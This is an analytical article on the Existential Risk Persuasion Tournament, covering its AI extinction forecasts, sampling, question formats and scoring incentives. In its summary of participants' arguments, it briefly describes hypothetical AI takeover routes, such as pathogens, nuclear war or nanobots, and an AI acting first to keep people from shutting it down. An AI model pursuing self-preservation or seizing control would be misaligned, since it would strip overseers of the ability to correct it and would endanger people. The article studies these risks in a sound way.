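# Reactions to the 2023 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament results

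## What did the tournament ask, and what did it find?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting study, from June to October 2022. FRI studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, and its researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger. It recruited 169 people, asked them how likely various disasters were to kill much or all of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and paid them to argue about it. FRI published the results in July 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. People have since argued about how to interpret that difference, mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI, and on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

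Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within two years. The evidence for their skill comes from Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project, which took part in government-funded tournaments. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview, Karger said that this work showed ordinary people matching or beating experts in some domains. The XPT set 89 superforecasters beside 80 experts, people whom FRI classed as specialists in one of the risks or in existential risk generally. About 30 of them were AI experts. (A post that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar for the EA Forum gives the two counts the other way round, but its table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which a pool of 80 could not have supplied.)

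Karger justified the tournament by arguing that policy debates about AI or pandemics already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states a number. Karger compared the XPT to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expected inflation. The forecasts may be wrong, but critics can at least say by how much and in which direction.

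### The set-up

Participants answered 59 questions on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate and related matters, some resolving within a few years and others not until the end of the century. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. FRI then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this sequence. In the final stage, participants read other teams' arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Team members did not have to agree on a forecast, so the published medians are medians of individual forecasts. FRI offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. On long-range questions, whose answers won't be known for decades, it scored participants on how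 well they predicted each other's forecasts.

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as either the end of the species or a fall in world population below 5,000. Both definitions are about deaths, so they exclude a future in which AI systems take permanent control but let most people live. That future would probably count as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People often compare Ord's estimate of 10% for AI by 2120 with the XPT figures, but his estimate covers more outcomes and a longer period.

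### The forecasts

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. FRI asked for these totals directly rather than adding up the separate risks. The medians for AI alone were as follows:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
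|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median is about 5.6 times the superforecasters' on catastrophe and about 8 times on extinction. (Hadshar's post rounds these to four and ten.) The ratio shrinks as the horizon lengthens. On extinction, it is 200 for 2030, 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. I would not give the 200 much weight, since a superforecaster who thinks "essentially never" still has to enter a number, and adding or removing one zero changes the ratio tenfold. Still, one would expect this pattern if the two groups disagreed partly about how soon AI becomes dangerous.

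The groups also differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, against 0.074% for the superforecasters. The gap in percentage points is small because both numbers are small, but the experts' median was 7.4 times as high, nearly the same ratio as for AI.

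Participants who rated the risk from AI high also tended to rate biological and nuclear risks high. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that this might come from a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, an explanation that concerns only AI, such as that the experts know the technology better or that the superforecasters had not kept up with it, can't account for everything in the table.

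Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and nuclear war about 17 times as likely as all natural causes combined. They put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01% in a survey after the tournament. The question was left out of the main event because FRI's funders worried that discussing it there might spread dangerous information.

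Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The estimate is rough because a ratio of medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio. For AI by 2100, it is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts; for nuclear war, it is about 2% for superforecasters. Most of the disagreement about AI extinction by 2100 therefore reflects disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe. For 2050, the AI shares are much further apart, at 4% for superforecasters and 22% for experts.

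Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither side materially moved the other during months of discussion. Events have not settled much so far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

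### What the two sides argued

Each team wrote a rationale summarising the main arguments its members had made. According to Hadshar's account of these rationales, the teams argued most about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way of killing nearly everyone.

On timing, the sceptics doubted that existing methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers had found scaling laws, regular improvements in AI models as developers add computing power and data, but these might stop holding, and progress would then depend on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. The sceptics also pointed to decades of failed predictions about AGI; one team cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The other side pointed to narrower predictions that progress had overtaken. One team listed PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen, all systems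 from 2022, and thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have given such abilities very low odds. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The argument about whether AI could kill everyone depended largely on the threshold of 5,000 survivors. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand, and argued that an AI at war with humanity would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which no AGI would bother to exterminate. Sceptics added that an AI would first need chips, mines and robot factories, and that several armed forces would try to stop it while it was getting them.

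Those who rated the risk higher suggested that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains, self-replicating nanobots, or technologies nobody has thought of yet. They argued that an AI able to improve its own design might develop methods that look fanciful today, and that it might need to succeed only once. I think their better reply to the point about remote tribes was that an AI could cause extinction unintentionally, without having to find the tribes. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet because servers run better in the cold.

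The logistics argument applies mainly to extinction, since killing 10% of humanity would not require finding people in places as remote as the Sahara. But the superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe were also less than a fifth of the experts', so they must have had other reasons for most of their doubt.

Some of it presumably came from the other disputes in the rationales. Teams disagreed about whether an AI would have any motive to harm people. Sceptics argued that it would have no ill intent and could find more resources in space than on Earth. Others replied that it might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, or consume what humans need while maximising its reward. Teams also disagreed about whether AI safety research would keep pace with AI development, and whether people would give AI control of dangerous systems. Several sceptics thought it obvious that nobody would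 put an AI in charge of anything as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and expected regulation to follow once the risk became plain. Their opponents expected people to hand over critical systems gradually because it would be efficient.

### What the closing survey adds

If superforecasters and domain experts disagreed only about when advanced AI will arrive, their forecasts should converge once both groups assume that it does. The tournament had no question that tested this, but a later survey asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arisen by 2070, and then to give the probability of human extinction. About 78 superforecasters and 23 domain experts answered. Their original median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.225% and 2% respectively, a little lower than in the full groups.

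Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median to 1% and the experts' to 6%. The ratio between them fell from about 9 to 6. A rough decomposition shows what that means. Suppose that nearly all the risk of AI extinction this century runs through AGI arriving by 2070. Then

P(extinction) ≈ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2070).

Dividing 0.225% by 1% implies that superforecasters gave AGI about a 22% chance of arriving by then. For experts, dividing 2% by 6% implies a 33% chance. The experts' higher probability of AGI contributes a factor of 1.5 to the gap, and their greater pessimism about what follows AGI contributes a factor of 6, so on these numbers timelines explain the smaller part of the disagreement.

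The survey also covered "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. Given transformative AI, the superforecasters again put the chance of extinction at 1%, but the experts put it at only 3%. By the same arithmetic, timing and danger each account for a factor of 3 in the gap between the groups. The groups were proportionally closer still over a longer period. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction by 2200 at 3% and the experts put it at 7%. So some of the apparent disagreement about danger may be about how quickly the danger plays out after AGI arrives.

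I would treat all of this as suggestive, because twenty-three experts is a small group. Worse, the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%, so part of their apparent jump from 0.225% to 1% could come from answering a broader question.

FRI also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would allocate resources to reducing these risks. In separate questions, they allocated an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except in the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, where nuclear risk came first and AI second. Hadshar attributes this to superforecasters seeing AI as underfunded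 at the margin while thinking nuclear risk deserved more money in total. A superforecaster could put the chance of AI extinction well below 1% and still want additional money to go to reducing AI risk.

### How precise the medians are

The Forecasting Research Institute published 95% confidence intervals with its medians. A commenter on the institute's announcement explained that these intervals describe what the median member of each group would say and don't include each forecaster's own uncertainty. Readers on the EA Forum noticed how narrow the intervals were. For superforecasters, the upper end of the interval for total extinction risk by 2100 was only about twice the lower end, which would seem absurdly confident if it measured a forecaster's uncertainty about the end of the century.

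The standard error of a median is roughly 1 / (2 f √n), where n is the number of people and f is how densely their answers cluster around the middle. Forecasters like round numbers, which makes f large, and 88 is a decent sample, so the median's confidence interval can be narrow even if nobody knows much about the future. If all 88 superforecasters had answered 0.4% while thinking the truth could lie anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, the interval would have had no width at all. Karger acknowledged to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the forecasts.

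The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research papers, published two evaluations of FRI's working paper in the summer of 2024. The evaluators wanted more statistical metrics and more formal inference. After the journal version came out, The Unjournal had the AI model Claude 4.5 compare it with the working paper. According to the resulting report, *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators complained that the intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, and that FRI had not estimated the dependence between forecasts and had aggregated them inappropriately. Claude judged that the journal version changed none of this, though The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be mistaken.

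The complaint about dependence seems right to me. FRI computed its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the participants and recording how much the median moves. An ordinary bootstrap treats participants as independent, but these participants had spent months in teams reading one another's arguments, so the published intervals probably understate the uncertainty even about the group medians.

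## Did the choice of participants or the wording of the questions create the gap?

### How FRI found its experts

FRI recruited its experts largely by asking for volunteers. It contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. In spring 2022 it posted a call on the EA Forum for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and told anyone unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway. Participants had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn between $2,000 and $10,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that about 500 people applied. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI ended up with 32 AI experts, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk,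 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

Those 80 people ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology. Karger called them a convenience sample and conceded that they were perhaps younger than most readers would expect experts to be. They also had more ties than the superforecasters to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

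One possible explanation for the gap is that FRI recruited people who already believed in AI risk and then reported their belief as expert opinion. As a rough bound on this effect, suppose that 42% of the AI experts had been to an EA meetup (the published figure is for all 80 experts, not just those on AI), and that every one of them gave a higher forecast than every AI expert who hadn't. Dropping them would lower the median to what had been the 29th percentile. Even in this extreme case, the gap would close only if about 29% of the AI experts had put extinction by 2100 at or below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Comparing the forecasts of AI experts who had and hadn't attended a meetup would test this directly, but a difference wouldn't show that EA had caused the worry, since some people presumably go to meetups because they are already worried.

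The nuclear forecasts don't fit well with the suspicion that the experts had simply absorbed EA opinion. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Ord, a prominent effective altruist, put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%, while the experts' median for nuclear extinction alone was 0.55%. But that median came from the nuclear specialists, who may have had fewer EA ties than the AI group.

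Selection may also have narrowed the gap. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts might have preferred to work on reducing the risks rather than forecast them. Three superforecasters also told Karger that they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters at large, and the published gap is too small.

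### Open minds and careers

In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Based on this difference, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement hypothesized that the experts who sign up and stay are likely to be high in openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a willingness to entertain unusual ideas, because spending months on a forecasting tournament is fairly normal for a superforecaster but odd for a busy researcher. The commenter suggested that such people may also be readier to accept that AI could end humanity this century.

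The commenter proposed giving every participant a personality test. If the hypothesis is right, experts should score higher on openness than superforecasters, and the difference between the people most worried about AI and the sceptics should be even larger. Another proposal was to recruit equally busy academics from fields unrelated to existential risk. If those who agreed to debate the subject with strangers for months also gave high risk forecasts, willingness to take part would look like a better explanation than expertise.

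The dropout figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the more sceptical experts had kept leaving, that alone should have raised the experts' median during the tournament. Instead, the AI experts' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6%, the initial figure Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris, to 3% at the end. The remaining experts may have lowered their forecasts by more than the departures raised the median. One participant who stayed said they did so because they had made a commitment, believed in the value of forecasting and wanted the money, which sounds more like conscientiousness than openness. Openness may still have determined who signed up.

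A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested more bluntly that people who make their careers in existential risk will rate the risk high, either because they chose the field thinking a catastrophe was likely or because they now depend on it for a living. The commenter claimed not to be quite that cynical, but thought this was the simplest explanation. People who chose the field out of worry may have had good reasons for worrying, which people protecting a salary may lack.

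Salaries could lead specialists to exaggerate the risk in their own field, but they don't easily explain why people who worried about AI also tended to worry about the other risks. An AI researcher gains little from alarm about nuclear weapons. A better test would compare the AI experts' forecasts for AI with those of the nuclear and climate experts, who have no stake in the answer. Copying would blur that comparison, since one biology expert wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they had just gone with everyone else's predictions on AI. To find out whether specialists were worried before they had a career to protect, researchers would have to record students' estimates before they chose a field and ask them again years later. Self-interest could also lower forecasts, since an engineer at an AI company has a financial reason to think that AI is safe.

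### Wider samples of AI researchers

If EA recruits explained the experts' pessimism, AI researchers in general should be much less worried. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes from AI a probability above 10%. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, so at least half of them were above 10%. The wider group therefore looks somewhat less worried, but a large minority still gave estimates far above the superforecasters' median of 2.13%.

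The comparison is loose because a "catastrophic outcome" need not meet the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The respondents also selected themselves, since only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2022 survey replied. If the 40% came from a survey with a similar response rate, and every researcher who ignored it would have answered 10% or less, the true share above 10% would be about 7%. The assumption about non-respondents is surely too extreme, but an EA Forum commenter reasonably argued that worried researchers are more likely to answer surveys about AI risk. The AI Impacts result makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the meetups, but it is weak evidence against the broader argument that worried people are more likely to volunteer.

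Field's own survey gives some evidence of what volunteers might have in common. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. The respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Many didn't know basic AI safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Safety researchers mostly rejected the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.57 on a five-point agreement scale. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry respondents 3.57. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

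A tournament that advertised for people who had studied existential risk would get a worried group, whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn them. If learning the arguments causes the worry, this selection is less of a reason to discount the experts' forecasts, because they were selected for knowing something relevant.

Some evidence suggests that exposure raises estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more. However, a talk can persuade people without being right. An audience with a median of 50% before the talk was also far more self-selected than the XPT's experts, and the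 word "unimpeded" encourages high answers.

### Were the superforecasters careless or badly informed?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote on LessWrong that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which made the problem look solvable. He found the others' scepticism easy to understand, since anyone who had followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration. He noticed nobody among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning, and saw little evidence that either group knew much about the subject that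 he didn't.

This is compatible with FRI's description of its sample, which included published researchers from top-ranked AI labs. FRI had only 32 AI experts to spread across its teams, and many experts left. Another participant remembered teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, so McCluskey may have had to judge expertise mostly by what people wrote.

Participants posting on Astral Codex Ten reported worse problems. One believed that FRI had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. He had a teammate who thought humans could go extinct only if God decided to end the world. Only about a third of his team joined the discussion. Another participant saw forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw one put the number of future humans below 100. A third participant saw equally baffling answers and thought FRI hadn't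 been very strict about whom it accepted as a superforecaster.

A participant from the sceptical side made the opposite complaint, that in their experience most of the AI-concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics such as Quintin Pope. Field's survey gives this a little support, because the respondents most concerned about AI were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning than the rest.

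Each of these people was describing their own team, and people with a grievance are more likely to post. Even if every story is true, careless answers could explain the gap only if they tended to be low. A few absurd forecasts barely move a median, and some would raise it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction than the rest. Careless people are presumably bad at this, so removing them might lower the superforecasters' median further. The superforecasters also matched the experts on the short-range questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, which would be surprising if most of them had been entering nonsense.

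McCluskey's complaint is more serious, because someone who dismisses AI progress as hype without looking into it will give low answers to every question about AI. If a whole group did this, its median would be low. But his account can't show how common this was outside his own team.

### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1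 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than before.

The Forecasting Research Institute had changed both the format, from percentages to odds, and the examples, and commenters on its announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One thought it was the format, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another suspected the string of examples with tiny probabilities, and suggested trying percentages with those examples and odds with everyday ones, such as the roll of a die.

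Earlier research does find that people respond differently to percentages and odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who wants to express "small but possible" might therefore choose a smaller number when answering in odds. *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events*, by Hazard and Peterson, also found a significant difference between the two formats in an experiment with fifty subjects. But it is hard to believe that format alone could produce a 600,000-fold difference.

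FRI's follow-up work suggests that the examples caused much of the difference. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. He said they might have been badly miscalibrated, or might just have meant that the risk is very low. In either case, we can learn almost nothing from the exact numbers they gave.

Could the answer format explain the gap between experts and superforecasters? An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format's effect was probably weaker in the tournament than among the public. The employee reasoned that most experts had already formed views on the risks, and that superforecasters should be familiar enough with probability not to be misled by the format. The commenter who had raised the issue replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. For example, switching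 to odds could lower the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four.

Although the commenter didn't spell this out, in that example the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. That would eliminate the gap and make the experts very slightly more optimistic. To close the gap, the experts' estimates would only have to fall by a factor about eight times larger than the superforecasters', which is small compared with a 600,000-fold shift. There is no evidence that this would happen, and experts with settled views might move less than superforecasters, but the published results don't rule it out.

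FRI has since worked on better ways to ask about very unlikely events. In a 2023 post written with FRI, Morris explained that people usually treat such events as impossible, but overestimate their probability once asked to think about them. FRI planned to test whether skilled forecasters could judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they could judge them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the answer. It also planned to ask forecasters whether a risk was higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

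Karger demonstrated the comparison method during his interview. Asked for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, Luisa Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000. So a comparison can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate. It's less clear what to compare AI extinction with, because it has no track record like the one for lightning deaths.

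By the September 2024 interview, FRI had collected a few hundred people's forecasts in a new experiment on low probabilities, and some methods were producing more accurate answers than others. It hadn't yet repeated the public survey's odds question with experts or superforecasters. In other FRI work on format, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had 1,147 people forecast ordinary quantities either by giving the probability of each range of values or by giving the values at set probabilities.

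Better methods might not narrow the gap between the groups. A commenter on Morris's post suspected that people whose real estimate is 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, and that the opposite mistake is much rarer. If so, the lowest forecasts are the most inflated, and correcting them would lower the superforecasters' median more than the experts' and increase the ratio between the two.

### The list of earlier estimates

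The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. An EA Forum commenter doubted that the experts ended up close to 5% by coincidence and suggested anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The commenter thought that experts hesitated to stray far from the list, while superforecasters were better at resisting its influence and noticed that most of the estimates came from EA sources.

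Both groups saw the same list of earlier estimates, so it can explain the gap only if it influenced the experts more. The first, private forecasts seem to fit that at a glance, with medians of 6% for AI experts and 0.5% for superforecasters. But the FRI employee's argument implies that experts who had thought about AI risk for years should have needed an anchor less. One participant had a simpler explanation for why the experts' forecasts resembled the earlier estimates, which is that both came from similar groups of people. FRI could test whether the list mattered by giving randomly chosen participants a different list, or none, and comparing their first forecasts.

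Another participant, who forecast a 22% chance of human extinction from AI, thought the list had held estimates down. He suspected that others had taken Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the extreme "doomer" position, and hadn't wanted to look even crazier.

Carlsmith may have influenced participants through his method as well as his number. He breaks the path to an AI catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. A member of one team recalled, with some uncertainty, that roughly an eighth of the team copied this method with their own figures. That member speculated that it tends to produce answers around 5%, because people can't picture each step properly and drift towards 50% on all of them. Six steps at 60% each, for instance, multiply to just under 5%. FRI could not prevent this kind of anchoring just by deleting every number from the list.

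The number of questions may also have affected the forecasts. A participant who withdrew early felt that being asked about extinction in about sixty slightly different ways was a bit like a push poll, a survey designed to plant an opinion. But everyone faced the same questions, so this might have raised both groups' medians without creating the gap.

### Extinction and loss of control

FRI's questions left out permanent loss of control. An EA Forum reader guessed that participants' estimates for it would fall between those for extinction and catastrophe. They might be higher than both, since people could lose control without a tenth of humanity dying. Another reader argued that the date on which humans lose control matters more than the date on which they die out, and was very sceptical that anyone could predict what would happen in between. FRI probably asked about extinction because it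 is easier to define than loss of control, which forecasters could disagree about even after the fact.

How much this omission contributed to the gap depends on why the superforecasters were sceptical. Those who rated extinction unlikely because they thought AI would struggle to kill the last people in the Sahara might have come much closer to the experts on a broader question that included loss of control, since their objection doesn't apply to it. Those who thought AI progress was hype would have given a low answer to both questions.

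## Why did months of paid debate change so few minds?

The AI experts halved their median forecast for extinction by 2100 during the tournament, while the superforecasters' median fell only slightly. The gap between the medians roughly halved in percentage points, but their ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he didn't put much weight on this change. It was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters. Uneven dropout also makes it hard to say how far individuals moved. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds.

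### What FRI paid for

FRI promised each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. It also offered ten prizes of $2,000 to people who filled in the sign-up survey, with better odds for those who forecast well.

For short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which means that people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. A simple rule of this kind fines forecasters the square of their error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has probability q, and reports p, expects a fine of

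q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q.

Hardly anyone will try harder today for a bonus due at the end of the century. So on the long-run questions about existential risk, FRI asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. It paid only for accurate predictions of the two groups' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The published medians come mainly from participants' own forecasts, which were unpaid.

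The tournament paid participants for predicting what other people thought, with no direct reward for a correct belief about 2100. Suppose a participant privately thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but correctly predicts that the experts' median will be 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. That participant gets a perfect score on both paid questions, and earns the same as someone who makes the same predictions but privately believes the chance is 0.001%.

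FRI also paid for persuasive writing. Participants voted for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed a stricter test before the tournament began. They wanted to credit an explanation with the improvement in its readers' accuracy:

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²,

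where p is a reader's forecast before seeing the explanation, Δ is how much the reader then changes it, and y is the outcome. A writer who persuades readers to move away from the truth loses points. Nobody can calculate this for 2100 yet, whereas FRI could count votes straight away. But people may find an explanation useful because it supports what they already think, and for the first part of the debate everyone's teammates came from their own side.

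Participants had no financial reason to change or defend their own forecasts for 2100, so the debate could produce agreement only through the arguments.

### The case for reciprocal scoring

The designers had good reasons for paying people to predict each other's forecasts. Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that forecasters learn from feedback and take more care when they expect it soon. A team can find out within days how well it predicted another team's forecasts, even if those forecasts concern events decades away. Karger and colleagues expected people without such feedback to make stronger forecasts driven by theory, as Tetlock had found in earlier research on political experts.

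Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might coordinate on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Once everyone has settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that Anna will always do the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach her answer, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

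The paper also gives a formula for what people will report if they care both about the truth, with weight α, and about matching the group, with weight π:

report = α/(α + π) × own estimate + π/(α + π) × expected group average.

Forecasters report honestly if they expect other people's careful estimates to resemble their own, because both terms then reward the same answer. If they think the group is biased, the terms reward different answers. With equal weights, someone who believes 20% and expects the group to say 3% would report 11.5%.

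FRI avoided that compromise in the XPT by asking separately for each participant's own belief. But asking people to predict superforecasters and experts as two groups made it easy to rely on stereotypes. The 2022 paper had warned that reciprocal scoring fails when people do this, for example by assuming that China hawks are obsessed with biological war and copying their supposed views. A participant who had noticed that experts worry more about AI could enter a high number for them and a low one for the superforecasters without examining either group's arguments. The tournament's results also cast doubt on the assumption that careful work leads everyone to the same answer.

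Some experimental evidence supports reciprocal scoring. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the third group was predicting a separate panel of skilled forecasters, which makes the experiment closer to proper proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring, where teams predict each other. It adds that researchers have yet to show whether the method works as well outside this set-up. Questions about 2100 pose a further problem because nobody knows whose forecasts would be a good proxy for the truth.

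### What participants blamed

McCluskey, the superforecaster who had struggled to interest his teammates in recent AI progress, thought that FRI had spread the debate too thinly over its 59 questions, and that the returns to further discussion fell sharply after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger one. A biology expert who took part agreed that there should have been fewer questions, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was coming round to the same view. (FRI didn't require anyone to answer everything. It asked participants for a random subset plus the main questions on existential risk.)

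Other participants blamed the format of the discussions. One had enjoyed many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their views, but doubted that any had taken place in a comment thread with hours or days between replies. This participant kept wanting to set up a chat server and arrange calls. Others disliked the large, mostly anonymous teams. Karger and colleagues had recommended anonymity in 2022 to stop friends on different teams from coordinating their answers.

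It didn't help that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when many people were tired and FRI no longer required them to post in the forum, as it had in the first team stage. One participant reported steadily losing motivation. The participant who pointed out that posting was no longer required thought this was a minor cause. They suspected that experts were biased towards high estimates and superforecasters towards low ones, and wondered whether months in separate teams had made people loyal to their own side.

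Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since the most active participants rarely changed their minds either. But they had to use the same format as everyone else, so the format could still be partly to blame.

Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and said their quality ranged from excellent to something like two ten-year-olds arguing about a subject they didn't understand. In some, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and they would get no further. In others, one person would point out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other would change their forecast.

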